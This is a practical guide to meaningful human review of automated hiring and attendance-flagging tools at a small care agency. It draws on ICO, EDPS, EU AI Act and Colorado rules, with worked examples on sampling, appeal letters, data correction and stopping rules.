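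The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager entered them.

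The ICO found employers working this way but doesn't say how many. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they had automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells to recruiters, so it has a commercial interest in the topic.

The EDPS adds that reviewers need enough time and must be able to override a system without fearing the consequences. The time they need depends on the task. Confirming that a photo shows somebody driving is quick, but deciding whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer.

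Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

| | Colorado | ICO | EDPS | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
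| Power | Authority to approve, modify or override | Authority and discretion to alter the decision | Able to override without fear | Able to override the output or stop the system |
| Knowledge | Training and an understanding of the output | Competence | Training and clear guidance | Competence and training |
| Material | Primary evidence | In its example, each candidate's answers as well as the score | Whatever is needed to evaluate the output | Enough to interpret the output correctly |
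| Cases | Those of people who ask for review | Every candidate's | Those where a person can still step in | No set number |

All four would reject a reviewer who signs whatever the tool produces, but they give small firms less help with practical questions. Colorado's "time reasonably necessary" and the EDPS's "sufficient time" leave the firm to work out how many minutes a review needs. Neither the ICO nor the AI Act tells reviewers to form a view before seeing the score. In the ICO's example of good practice, a recruiter reads the scores together with the candidates' answers.

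The texts also give little guidance on whether the reviewer can be the person who made the original decision. Colorado's August proposal came closest. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it required that the reviewer, whenever feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor one of their subordinates. In a firm with one manager, that rules out almost everybody, so the agency should check whether the adopted rules kept this wording. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features.

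Legal 500 reports that speakers at Colorado's October hearing asked whether the state should judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changed the outcome. Quality is the better standard. A reviewer who reads everything and agrees with the tool has done her job, and judging her by outcomes would give her a reason to reverse good decisions. But if she hasn't changed any decisions in two years, someone should find out why.

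### Giving the reviewer real authority

Officials have often allowed staff to override a tool but made it hard for them to do so. The EDPS describes software that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them.

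In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices sent to people on welfare. Many had the power to intervene and understood the system well enough to do so, but they processed the notices without a proper review, partly because their employer set targets that rewarded the number issued.

A small firm can avoid some of this with a short written note. The agency's owner could write that the manager may decide against any tool without asking first, and that nobody will blame her for a reasonable override if the tool later proves right. The owner should also drop any target for how fast she clears applications or flags. If the owner and the manager are the same person, the note still helps as a reminder on a busy day.

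The reviewer for Tool A should know from experience what home carers do. She also needs to know where the tool goes wrong. The agency's tests showed that it used to mark down foreign care certificates, so she can keep a one-page list of such faults and practise on a few applications that Tool A got wrong. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed that suppliers explain which data a tool uses, how to find the main factors behind an output and how to adjust the tool. The manager can ask for those instructions even if the agency is outside Colorado.

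She must also be able to act before the decision takes effect. The agency's software should hold every rejection email and warning letter until she has finished her review. This gives her time to invite an applicant whom Tool A ranked low, ask for a missing document, drop a warning or correct an attendance record. She should also be able to stop using the tool altogether. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the authorities.

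### Judging first and looking second

The manager has already decided to read every application before she opens Tool A's ranking. The procedure could work like this:

1. The office assistant gives her the applications in random order, without their ranks.
2. She reads each one against the written list of what the job requires, marks it "interview" or "reject" and adds a short reason.
3. The assistant opens the ranking and picks out the applications on which she and the tool disagree.
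4. She rereads those and makes a final decision. She can change her mind only for a reason that she can find in the application.

The last rule prevents her from simply deferring to the tool. To interview someone, she needs a reason such as "I missed his two years at a hospice" rather than just "Tool A put him 12th".

Judging the applications first stops the rank from anchoring her. It also helps her in Colorado, which presumes that the output influenced a decision if she reviewed it "before or during" that decision. The presumption wouldn't apply if she opened the ranking only after her decisions were final. Reopening cases in step 4 brings the ranking back into the decision, but her dated first marks are good evidence that she had already analysed the applications independently.

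Judging applications before seeing the tool's ranking takes considerably more time. Reading 300 applications with the ranking in view, at three minutes each, takes 15 hours a year. Forming and recording a judgement first might take five minutes each, or 25 hours. Suppose that her shortlist of 30 and the tool's top 30 have 18 names in common. Rereading the 24 applications that appear on only one list takes another 2 hours. Judging first then takes 27 hours in total, 12 more than reading with the ranking in view.

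Although Tool A no longer saves any reading, the agency has a reason to keep it as a second check on the manager's decisions. In the earlier test, she turned down 6 of 60 suitable applicants on her first reading, and the tool might have drawn her attention to some of them. But if a year of rereading never gives her a good reason to change a decision, she could switch the ranking off and save the 2 hours.

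Leaving a day between the first and second readings may help, because people tend to defend what they have written down. Judging first isn't worth the trouble for Tool C's invitations, since the manager has already chosen the applicant and only needs to check that the letter is correct.

### What the agency's hours buy

At five minutes a case, the manager's main options for Tool A look like this:

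| What she reads | Applications | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 300 | 25 hours |
| Only the top 30 | 30 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| A random 20 of the other 270 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| A random 59 of the other 270 | 59 | 4 hours 55 minutes |

Reading only the top 30 takes little time, but it can't uncover false rejections. To find those, she can read a random sample of the other 270. Suppose the tool has wrongly rejected 5% of them, or about 13 people. Each application she draws has a 95% chance of not being one of those, so the chance that a sample of 20 includes none is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of drawing at least one. Reading 59 would raise that chance to at least 95%, though slightly fewer would be enough in a pool as small as 270.

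These figures assume that she recognises every suitable applicant she reads about. If she misses one in ten, as she did in the test, her chance of finding a false rejection in a sample of 20 falls to about 60%.

If she finds no wrong rejections in a sample of 20, she should not take much comfort from it, because the true share could still be as high as 14%, or nearly 40 people. If she finds one, her best estimate of the share is about 5%, and she ought to read the remaining 250. That takes another 20 hours 50 minutes and brings her total to the full 25 hours.

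Sampling saves the most time when the tool makes few mistakes. Reading the top 30 and a sample of 20 takes 4 hours 10 minutes. If she reads everything whenever she finds a mistake, she will spend an average of about 17.5 hours a year if the tool wrongly rejects 5%, or about 8 hours if it wrongly rejects only 1%.

The assistant should choose the 20 with a random number generator, because she would learn little about the applicants near the bottom if he just took those ranked 31 to 50. He should also shuffle them in with the top 30 and remove the ranks. Otherwise she will know which ones the tool rejected and may read them less generously.

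#### How much review each level justifies

At the basic level, an occasional check is enough. If the agency used a tool to choose which past applicants to email about an open day, a yearly check of 20 people the tool left out would be plenty.

At the standard level, a person has to examine the original information before anyone loses out. For a ranking tool like Tool A, that means reading all 300 applications, which would take her about 15 hours. She can have the ranking in view as she reads. Reading only the top 30, however carefully, wouldn't meet this standard.

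The strict level, where Tool A currently is, adds the independent first judgement, so the full procedure takes about 27 hours. A firm at this level can read the top-ranked applications and a sample of the others, but it should do this only when it can't read them all and the tool has passed the strict tests. A sample of 20 is too small here, since it would miss a 5% fault more than one time in three. If the manager read a sample of 59 as well as the top 30, she would read 89 applications in 7 hours 25 minutes. She would read the rest if she found even one false rejection.

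Sampling protects applicants mainly by exposing a bad tool. It does little for any one applicant, because a good carer at number 140 has only about a 7% chance of being in a sample of 20 and a 22% chance of being in a sample of 59. It also doesn't satisfy the ICO, which expects meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate. A British firm that sampled would have to treat the unread rejections as automated decisions and provide the legal safeguards for them.

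The agency can manage the full reading. It receives about six of its 300 applications a week, so the first reading takes half an hour a week, or two and a half hours for each person it hires. A firm with 3,000 applications would need 250 hours and might have to sample or use a simpler filter, such as asking whether the applicant can work weekends.

### Reviewing Tool B's flags

Tool B's flags need a different procedure because the manager looks at a case in response to the flag. She therefore already suspects that something is wrong with the attendance record when she opens it.

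The office assistant can weaken that suspicion by mixing each month's three or four flagged records with the same number of unflagged ones and removing the flags before he gives her the pile. In a firm of 25 she will sometimes guess which is which, but she now has to decide for herself which records look worrying. She may also notice an unflagged carer whose attendance is as poor as a flagged colleague's, in which case she should treat the two alike. Reviewing 80 records a year at five minutes each takes 6 hours 40 minutes.

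She then checks the records behind the attendance data, not just the data that Tool B used.

| What Tool B counted | Where she looks | What she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Late arrivals | Rota and log of client visits | The rota left ten minutes for a 25-minute drive |
| A missed shift | Messages between staff | A colleague had agreed to swap, and nobody updated the rota |
| Absences | Leave requests and the carer's own explanation | Jury service |
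| Several Mondays off | Earlier months and a conversation | Regular hospital treatment |

Suppose Tool B flags a carer who was late five times in a month. Her attendance record confirms all five, but according to the visit log, she left the previous client on schedule each time. The rota had not allowed enough time for the journey. The manager should correct the rota and drop the case. If the manager had checked only the attendance record, she would have warned the carer for the agency's mistake.

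Before deciding on a warning, the manager talks to the carer. "What happened on the 14th?" is a better opening than "The system has flagged you", because the carer can answer it without arguing with a score. If the reason is medical, the manager should write down only what she needs. "Hospital appointment, letter seen" is enough without the diagnosis. The law may protect some absences, and a flag doesn't show which ones.

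After writing down her decision, she opens Tool B's score. If it is much worse than she expected, she goes back to the records to find out what the tool counted. Conversations about 40 flags, at ten minutes each, would take another 6 hours 40 minutes a year.

#### When a carer could lose her job

The agency has decided to ignore Tool B's flags when a carer's job is at risk, but this is harder than it sounds. If the manager opens a carer's record only because Tool B flagged her, the tool has already influenced the case, even if the manager never thinks about the flag again.

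She can avoid this if each month she checks the record of every carer on a final warning, flagged or not. If two carers are on final warnings all year, she has 24 records to read, which takes 2 hours. Before she dismisses anyone, a second person with the power to stop the dismissal should examine the case.

Tool B's reviews then take about 15 hours 20 minutes a year. With the 27 hours for Tool A, the manager spends roughly 42 hours a year on reviews, or just under 50 minutes a week. Nearly two-thirds of that time goes on hiring. If she has to cut back in a busy month, she should delay the warnings rather than sign them unread, because hiring decisions are often urgent and most warnings can wait.

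### What to write down

In Colorado, written records help an employer rebut the presumption that an AI tool influenced a decision. Staney writes that in 20 years in recruitment he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision. Firms instead tracked how fast recruiters worked.

The law firm Seyfarth describes the August proposal as making human review "a staffed, documented process". Truyo, which sells software for managing AI and so has a commercial interest in record-keeping, suggests recording the reviewer's identity, the time, the evidence considered, the relevant information about the tool, the decision and the written reasons. A firm of 25 could keep these records in a spreadsheet, with one row for each review.

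The row for applicant 140 might show that the manager read the form and CV on 9 March from 14:05 to 14:10. She first marked the applicant "interview" because the applicant had nursed a parent for four years and could drive. Tool A ranked the applicant 140th. The manager read the application again and kept her decision because the tool had apparently given no credit for unpaid care.

She must write the first mark before she sees the rank, or the row won't be evidence that she judged independently. It helps if the spreadsheet saves old versions or if she emails each batch of marks to the assistant before he opens the ranking. The log can also show that she can't have read the applications properly, for example if it records 40 in 20 minutes or repeats the phrase "lacks experience" 200 times.

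The records should be factual and polite. Applicants and staff can often ask to see the data a firm holds about them, and a note such as "seems difficult" would be hard to defend.

### When one person does everything

At the agency, the manager chose the tools, uses them and reviews their output, so she may be reluctant to conclude that a tool she picked works poorly. Seeded cases can show whether she still catches errors, but somebody else has to plant them. She has four ways to get a fresh look at the decisions themselves.

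A second reader is the simplest option. The senior carer who helped to build the reference set could read 20 of the manager's rejections a year without seeing her marks or the tool's, which would take 1 hour 40 minutes. He knows the job and would notice if the manager kept rejecting the same kind of person. But he works for her and may hesitate to say so. It helps if he hands in his marks before he sees hers, so that he can't adjust them. He shouldn't review Tool B's flags, since that would give him his colleagues' attendance records and perhaps their medical information.

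An outside adviser, such as an HR consultant, is more independent and better suited to dismissals. Under Colorado's October draft, as Mondaq explains, an external reviewer could qualify if the firm remained accountable, the reviewer had authority to change the decision, and the contract protected individual decisions from the firm's influence. The firm could still supervise how the adviser ran the reviews. Most consultants only give advice, so the contract would have to say that the agency will follow the adviser's decision. An adviser who wants to be hired again still has some reason to please the manager.

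The manager could also wait before sending a warning. If she writes it on Tuesday evening and rereads the records on Wednesday morning, she may notice something she missed when she was tired or annoyed. Rereading takes about five minutes a case. However, she still has the same blind spots, so a delay can't replace a second reviewer when somebody's job is at stake.

The last option is a swap, in which managers at two small firms review some of each other's cases. It takes only their time, and neither works for the other. But there is little evidence on how well swaps work, and the other manager cannot change the agency's decisions. At best, she can tell the agency's manager that she would have interviewed four of the 20 people who were turned down.

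The privacy problems are serious. Another care agency is likely to know the local carers, and an applicant may work there and not want her employer to know she is looking for another job. Removing names may not be enough, because a CV that lists three local care homes and a college could still identify her. A firm in another trade or a distant town is a safer partner, though a manager who has never run a care service will be worse at judging carers.

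If the agency arranges a swap, it should first get legal advice on whether it may share the applications and what it must tell applicants. A written agreement should then cover who may see the files and when the partner will delete them. The firms should exchange as few applications as possible and leave out names, contact details, employers and pay. Disciplinary cases shouldn't be swapped, because they contain too much about a person's health and family, and removing those details would also remove the reasons for the absences. The managers could instead exchange invented cases based on mistakes they have seen, which would protect everyone's privacy but test only the managers' general judgement.

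Colorado makes some allowance for small firms when a person asks for a review of a decision that went against them. Under the October draft, whether a review was commercially reasonable depended partly on the firm's size and capacity, the cost and the availability of reviewers. It also depended on the harm the decision caused and whether the firm could reverse it, so a small firm would have weaker grounds for refusing to review a dismissal than a first warning. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the adopted rules specify when a company can decline such a request.

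The agency has the senior carer review a sample of Tool A's rejections each year, and it waits overnight before giving a first warning. It pays an outside adviser to review each proposed dismissal. The adviser sees the rota, the visit log and the carer's own account, but not Tool B's flags. If the adviser decides against the dismissal, the carer keeps her job.

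## Telling people, correcting errors and hearing appeals

The agency's reviewers rely on application forms, rotas and visit logs, and a mistake in those records can mislead them as easily as it can skew a tool's output. Often only the applicant or carer can spot the mistake. For example, a job applicant knows that she started a job in 2022, not 2025, and a rental applicant knows that the eviction on her tenant-screening report belongs to someone with the same name.

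People can't correct a firm's mistake about them unless they know what the firm believed and how to object. The table shows what the main laws require for the firms and decisions they cover. Two are older American laws: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers lenders, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers reports sold by credit bureaus, background-check firms and tenant-screening companies.

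| Law | Before use | After an adverse decision | Access and correction | Reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Notice, which can be a public one | Written explanation within 30 days | 45 days (August draft) | Human review where commercially reasonable, within 45 days (August draft) |
| California privacy regulations | Detailed notice, usually with an opt-out | Explanation only on request | 45 days, extendable to 90 | Needed if the firm offers an appeal instead of an opt-out |
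| ECOA | No notice about tools | Decision within 30 days of a complete application, with reasons or the right to ask for them | No separate right | No right |
| FCRA | Employers need written permission to get a report | Notice naming the company that supplied the report | Free copy on request within 60 days; disputes usually settled in 30 | No right to a new decision |
| EU and UK data protection law | Notice of solely automated decisions | EU: explanation on request. UK: information about the decision | One month, extendable by two | Usually a right to human intervention and to contest a solely automated decision |

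Colorado adopted its final rules in November, so a firm should check the August deadlines against the adopted text.

### Notice before use

In Colorado, a firm can post a prominent public notice where people deal with the firm instead of notifying each person separately, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. The agency could put this above its application form: "We use software to rank applications. Our manager reads every application before she sees the ranking. The software can't read photographs of CVs, so please type your answers." The last sentence helps applicants most because they can act on it.

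California requires more detail, which the National Law Review lists as the tool's purpose, the types of personal information it uses, any human role, and either how to opt out or which exception applies. *Reminder* (2026), from the American law firm Taft, points out that a business offering an opt-out will probably need another way to decide the cases of people who opt out.

A business can avoid having to offer an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An appeal process is usually cheaper because only people who are unhappy with the result will use it. An opt-out protects people before anything goes wrong, but they have to guess whether the tool will treat them badly. People who appeal already know the result, but they have to notice a mistake and challenge it.

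From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require deployers of the high-risk systems on its list to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using one at work.

### A reason the person can use

Colorado's Act gives a deployer 30 days to explain an adverse decision that a covered tool materially influenced. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law required the explanation to describe the decision, the roles of the tool and any people involved, and the principal reasons. If a score was one of those reasons, the deployer had to disclose the score and the data behind it. The deployer also had to name any fact that led to automatic rejection and say what information was missing.

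A deployer would have broken the law under the draft if it couldn't explain how the tool influenced the decision. A small firm should therefore ask the supplier for sample explanations before buying a ranking tool, because the firm can't tell someone why the tool ranked her 212th if the supplier doesn't know.

American lenders have worked under a similar rule for decades. When a lender gives reasons under ECOA, it can't just say that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Under Colorado's draft, a firm that already sends an ECOA or FCRA notice doesn't need to send a second one, but it has to add instructions for finding out about the tool and exercising the Colorado rights, and send everything within 30 days.

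In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to understand which of her data the company had used and how, and that giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

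Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It can apply even when a human decides, as long as the decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects the person.

#### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose the agency rejects an applicant called Ms Marsh. It could send her this:

> Thank you for your interest in our agency. After careful consideration, we have decided to proceed with candidates whose experience more closely matches our needs.

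Or it could send her this:

> Dear Ms Marsh,
>
> We won't be inviting you to an interview for the home carer post. We ask for two years of care work, paid or unpaid. Your form shows one year, at Maple House from March 2025 to March 2026.
>
> Our manager read your application and made this decision. We also use software that ranks applications, and it placed yours 212th of 300, mainly because of your length of experience. The manager wrote down her decision before she saw the ranking.
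>
> The facts we used about you are on the next page. If any are wrong, or if we have missed something, you can reply to this email or call us. Someone who didn't make the first decision will look at your application again. Asking for this won't count against you.
>
> The page linked below lists the software's name, version and supplier, and where we got our information. It also explains your rights and how to use them.

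The agency could send the first letter to all 290 unsuccessful applicants without changing a word. Ms Marsh started at Maple House in March 2022, so the second letter lets her see within seconds that the agency has the wrong date.

A letter can be specific enough to meet a legal test and still hide this. Under the August draft, "credit score and length of employment" counted as specific enough reasons for an adverse decision. If the agency had written only "length of employment", Ms Marsh might have assumed that other applicants had ten years' experience, compared with her four. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the Colorado rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that an invitation to appeal isn't enough if people can't work out the grounds for the decision.

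The second letter takes longer to write, but the manager already records a short reason for each rejection. If the office assistant needs two minutes to copy that reason into a template, 290 letters a year take 9 hours 40 minutes.

CCIA, the technology trade association, warned that a broad definition of adverse decisions would make firms send so many notices about matters such as shift changes that they would have less time for people who had lost a job. That would be a serious problem for an agency that changes its rota every day. However, Mondaq lists routine operational decisions among the Act's exclusions, so the objection is much weaker for job rejections and dismissals.

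### Correcting one date and deciding again

Ms Marsh had typed 2025 instead of 2022 on the form. Tool A's low ranking and the manager's rejection both relied on this wrong date. The two results seemed to confirm each other, so no disagreement prompted the agency to do a second reading.

In Colorado, she can ask for the personal data behind the decision. Under the August draft, this included her rank and anything the tool inferred about her, with any internal codes explained. The firm could ask for documents to support a correction if it needed them. If it had obtained the data from someone else and had no evidence that they were accurate, her statement that they were wrong was enough to support the correction.

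ColoradoBiz notes that employers don't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Ms Marsh therefore can't demand a better rank, but she can have the date corrected. The draft then required the firm to repeat the decision using the right data and send her the result.

The agency handles her case like this:

1. On day 1, it sends the letter and the facts it used.
2. On day 3, Ms Marsh replies with a payslip from April 2022.
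3. On day 4, the assistant corrects the date and keeps a record of the old one.
4. On day 8, the outside adviser reads the corrected application without seeing the manager's first mark or Tool A's rank. The agency doesn't use the senior carer because he works for the manager.
5. On day 9, the agency tells Ms Marsh the result.

| | First decision | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Start date at Maple House | March 2025 | March 2022 |
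| Care experience | 1 year | 4 years |
| Meets the two-year requirement | No | Yes |
| Tool A's rank | 212 | 24 |
| Human decision | Reject | Interview |

The assistant runs Tool A again only after the adviser has decided, because Colorado's August draft didn't allow automated decision-making tools to assist in the review.

The legal deadlines would be far too long for this job. Under the August draft, a firm had 45 days to answer a request for data and another 45 to answer a request for correction. According to *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, it also had to acknowledge a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. If Ms Marsh made these requests one after another and the agency used every day allowed, including 30 for the first letter, she would wait 165 days. The agency hires someone about every five weeks, so it would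 fill four posts in that time. Sending the facts with the letter saves her at least one of those requests.

The draft also required firms to suspend an adverse decision, where possible, while they corrected the data. A manager can easily put a warning on hold, but suspending a rejection means keeping a post open while clients need visits. If the agency has already filled the post, it can interview Ms Marsh for the next one, but she may have lost five weeks' pay.

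The FCRA handles this better. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report must first send her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. She can then point out a mistake while the job is still open.

### When a firm may decline a review

Colorado's right to human review applies only to the extent that review is commercially reasonable, so a firm should read the adopted rules on refusing requests before it refuses one.

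In the August draft, the firm had to prove with specific evidence that a review wasn't reasonable, and no single factor, such as cost, was decisive. If a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, the state presumed that a review was reasonable. The firm could rebut this by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

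In one of the draft's examples, a landlord doesn't renew a tenant's lease because a tool predicts that she won't pay the rent. Her record lists breaches of her rental agreement but omits investigations that cleared her of some of them. Since the tool never had that information, checking whether it worked properly would be useless, and the reviewer has to consider her evidence instead.

In another example, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer finds that the tool worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold, and ends the review. That is enough if her only complaint is that the tool malfunctioned. But if she says that the score is out of date or the threshold is unreasonable, the reviewer hasn't answered her. At the agency, an applicant with 23 months' experience should be able to ask whether the two-year rule makes sense in her case.

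The EU and UK rights to human intervention have no exception for reviews that cost too much, although a firm can refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The rights apply only to solely automated decisions, so a rejected job applicant may first have to argue about how much a manager was involved in the decision.

The time reviews take is a weak reason for the agency to refuse them. If 5% of its 290 unsuccessful applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the adviser would need about seven hours a year.

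Ignoring the requests could cost much more. Levi and Ghaemmaghami put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation and say the 60-day period for fixing violations doesn't cover knowing or repeated ones. They say this option to fix violations ends on 1 January 2030, whereas Barnes & Thornburg say it lasts through 2030. It is safer for a firm to plan around the earlier date.

### How many mistakes appeals reveal

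Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that in 2023 people appealed about 12% of refusals to approve care in advance by Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. The plans fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals. In plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed refusals.

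The Medicare Advantage figures mean that insurers reversed about 10% of all their refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82% reversal rate among appealed refusals can't be applied to all refusals. The figures also don't show whether the 88% of refusals that nobody appealed were right. Some reversals may have happened because a doctor sent a missing document, which isn't quite the same as the insurer making a mistake.

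These figures cover refusals made with and without AI, and they may not apply to hiring. Doctors often help patients appeal, but a rejected job applicant usually has no such help and may have applied to several other employers at the same time. Comparable figures for job applicants are hard to find, and a small firm would have too few appeals to calculate a reliable rate.

Suppose 20 of the agency's rejections each year are based on a wrong fact. With the detailed letter, half of those people might notice the mistake, a fifth of those might appeal, and four-fifths of the appeals might succeed. The agency would correct one or two cases a year (20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6). With the empty letter, perhaps one person in 20 would suspect a mistake, and the agency would correct about one case every six years. These shares are invented, but they show how a firm could make the same mistake every few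 weeks and receive almost no appeals.

People who appeal also tend to have more time and confidence, better English or more knowledge of their rights than those who don't. If recent migrants appeal less often than other applicants, correcting only the appealed cases will help the other applicants more. Even where the law forbids retaliation, a carer who gets a warning may keep quiet because she needs the manager to approve her holidays.

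Even a confident person with a good letter can't detect some mistakes. Ms Marsh can spot a wrong date, but she sees only her own application, so she can't tell that Tool A gives points for an irrelevant phrase. The agency has to find that kind of fault through testing.

To correct wrong facts, the agency can follow the FCRA's timing and ask people to check their details before it decides. When Ms Marsh applies, the software could email her: "You told us that you worked at Maple House from March 2025 to March 2026, which is one year. Please reply within three days if this is wrong." Correcting a date is easier than challenging a rejection, so more people would probably do it. If half of the 20 people noticed the mistake and nine in ten of them replied, the agency would correct nine cases a year before the manager read the applications.

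## Running the safeguards in a small business

The email asking Ms Marsh to confirm her dates will help next year's applicants only if somebody checks that the software still sends it. A large company would give that job to its compliance department. At the agency, staff have to fit it around the rota, so the procedure must be short enough for busy people to keep following it.

### One name, one page and one log

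Each tool needs one person responsible for it. The manager takes on Tools A and B because she uses them and would probably notice a problem first. Because the manager also chose the tools, the office assistant runs the checks, and he can switch off either tool without asking her. Only the agency's owner can switch it back on. Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it, because losing a few hours to a needless stop is less serious than somebody losing a job, which can happen if a faulty tool is left running.

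The person responsible keeps a one-page record. Tool A's looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A second look at home-carer applications after the manager has marked them |
| Not to be used for | Office jobs, or choosing which applications to read |
| Version | 5.2, tested in January |
| People | Manager responsible; assistant can stop it; owner approves any restart |
| Level of safeguards | Strict, until a new test shows that its influence has fallen |
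| Known faults | Ignores foreign care certificates unless the setting is on; can't read photographed CVs |
| If it is off | Read applications in the order they arrive |

The last row is easy to forget, but it matters because a firm with no other way to do the work will find reasons to keep using a faulty tool.

Tool C's page mostly covers what staff must not do. Barnes & Thornburg recommend written guidance on which AI tools employees may use, for which tasks, and when they need approval. The agency does this in one sentence: "Use the chatbot to write to people we have already chosen, and never to compare, score or summarise people."

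The decision log is the spreadsheet where the manager already records her reviews. It needs one more column, for the version of the tool that produced each output. If a version turns out to be faulty, the agency can use that column to find everyone affected. The Colorado General Assembly lists version identifiers and changelogs among the records a deployer may need to keep.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, warns that detailed records of each review could expose businesses in later lawsuits. A log full of rushed reviews would indeed help a rejected applicant's lawyer, but a firm without a log would struggle to prove that it had reviewed anyone properly.

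### A calendar of checks

| When | Check | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Compare each tool's version number with its page; look for very short reviews and repeated reasons | Assistant |
| After every update, and at least every six months | Rerun the reference set | Assistant |
| Every six months | Work out Tool A's influence from the manager's first and final marks; read complaints and corrections together | Manager |
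| Yearly | Measure Tool B's influence, pool selection rates, have the senior carer read a sample of rejections, and decide whether to keep each tool | Owner and manager |
| Without warning, about ten times a year for each of Tools A and B | Plant a seeded case | Assistant |

The business should rerun the reference set regularly even when the version number stays the same, because a supplier can change the model behind a product without renaming it. The assistant should save the tool's output on every case, not just the number of errors. If Tool A makes three errors before an update and three after it, the totals are the same, but the errors may affect six different people.

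### Reading the signs together

No single measure can show whether the tool or the reviewer has changed. The manager learns more by comparing three of them:

| Overrides | Time per review | Errors on the reference set | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Steady | Fall | The tool has improved |
| Fall | Falls | Steady | The reviewer has stopped checking |
| Rise | Steady or longer | Rise | The tool has got worse |
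| Rise | Steady | Steady | The applicants, the job or the reviewer has changed |

Review time can also drop for harmless reasons, such as the manager becoming quicker at reading a familiar form. If her reasons are still specific, there's probably nothing wrong, but if they have become repetitive, the assistant should ask her to reread a few applications.

Small numbers also vary a lot by chance. Suppose the manager correctly overrides one in eight of Tool B's 40 flags, or five in a typical year. Even if nothing changed, she would make two or fewer overrides in about 11% of years. After a single low year, the agency should check the log and wait for more evidence before blaming anyone.

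Selection rates become more useful when the agency pools several years of data. In the test on old applications, 24 of 200 women and 6 of 100 men reached Tool A's top 30, a gap that luck could explain. If the same rates held for three years, the totals would be 72 of 600 women and 18 of 300 men, and the p-value would be below 0.01. Pooling makes sense only while the tool stays much the same. If an update in the second year removed the cause of the gap, the three-year totals would mix results from before and after the update and wouldn't show how the current tool performs.

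The content of complaints is more useful than their number, which may rise because the tool got worse or because the agency started sending letters that people can understand. If two applicants both report that the software missed their night shifts, they have probably found a fault, even if nobody else complained all year.

### Seeded cases

The seeded cases in the calendar show whether the manager still notices wrong outputs.

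For Tool B, the assistant takes an old attendance record that the tool wrongly flagged, changes the dates and adds it to the monthly pile. The record shows five late arrivals, and the visit log shows that the rota caused them. The manager catches the mistake if she decides against a warning because the rota was to blame. He leaves the names off the whole pile until she has checked the logs, then tells her which record he planted, so that she never questions a carer about something that didn't happen.

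For Tool A, he takes an old application from someone both readers judged suitable and gives it a new name and a false rank of 230. She catches the error if her final decision is still "interview". He removes the application before any letters go out.

Suppose she catches 4 of Tool B's first 10 seeded cases. Her catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. If Tool B wrongly flags five records a year, that range means one to four carers might get an undeserved warning. After four years at the same rate, she would have caught 16 of 40, and the interval would narrow to about 25% to 57%. The agency should therefore keep a running total and start a new one if the reviewer or the procedure changes.

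Ten cases are enough to show that she almost certainly isn't catching nine mistakes in ten, because the top of the interval is 74%. The agency can act on that without waiting four years. It can look at the six she missed, and if she didn't open the visit log for five of them, it can add a box to the log where she must record what she found there. Even somebody who catches 10 out of 10 could have a true rate as low as 69%.

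Planted cases probably make reviewers look better than they are. With ten planted and about five real mistakes a year, the manager sees three times as many wrong flags as usual, and people look harder when they expect to find something. The assistant can also plant only the kinds of mistake he has thought of. The manager should know that he plants cases, but not when. The owner should promise not to use the results to discipline her, because that threat would give her a reason to hunt for the planted cases and rush the rest.

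### A rule for stopping

The agency writes its stopping rule before anything goes wrong, when nobody is under pressure to fill a shift. It switches off Tool A or B if:

- the tool makes more than three harmful errors among the reference set's 60 main cases;
- the version has changed and nobody has rerun the reference set within a week;
- two people report the same kind of mistake and the supplier can't explain it; or
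- the person responsible for the tool leaves and nobody replaces her.

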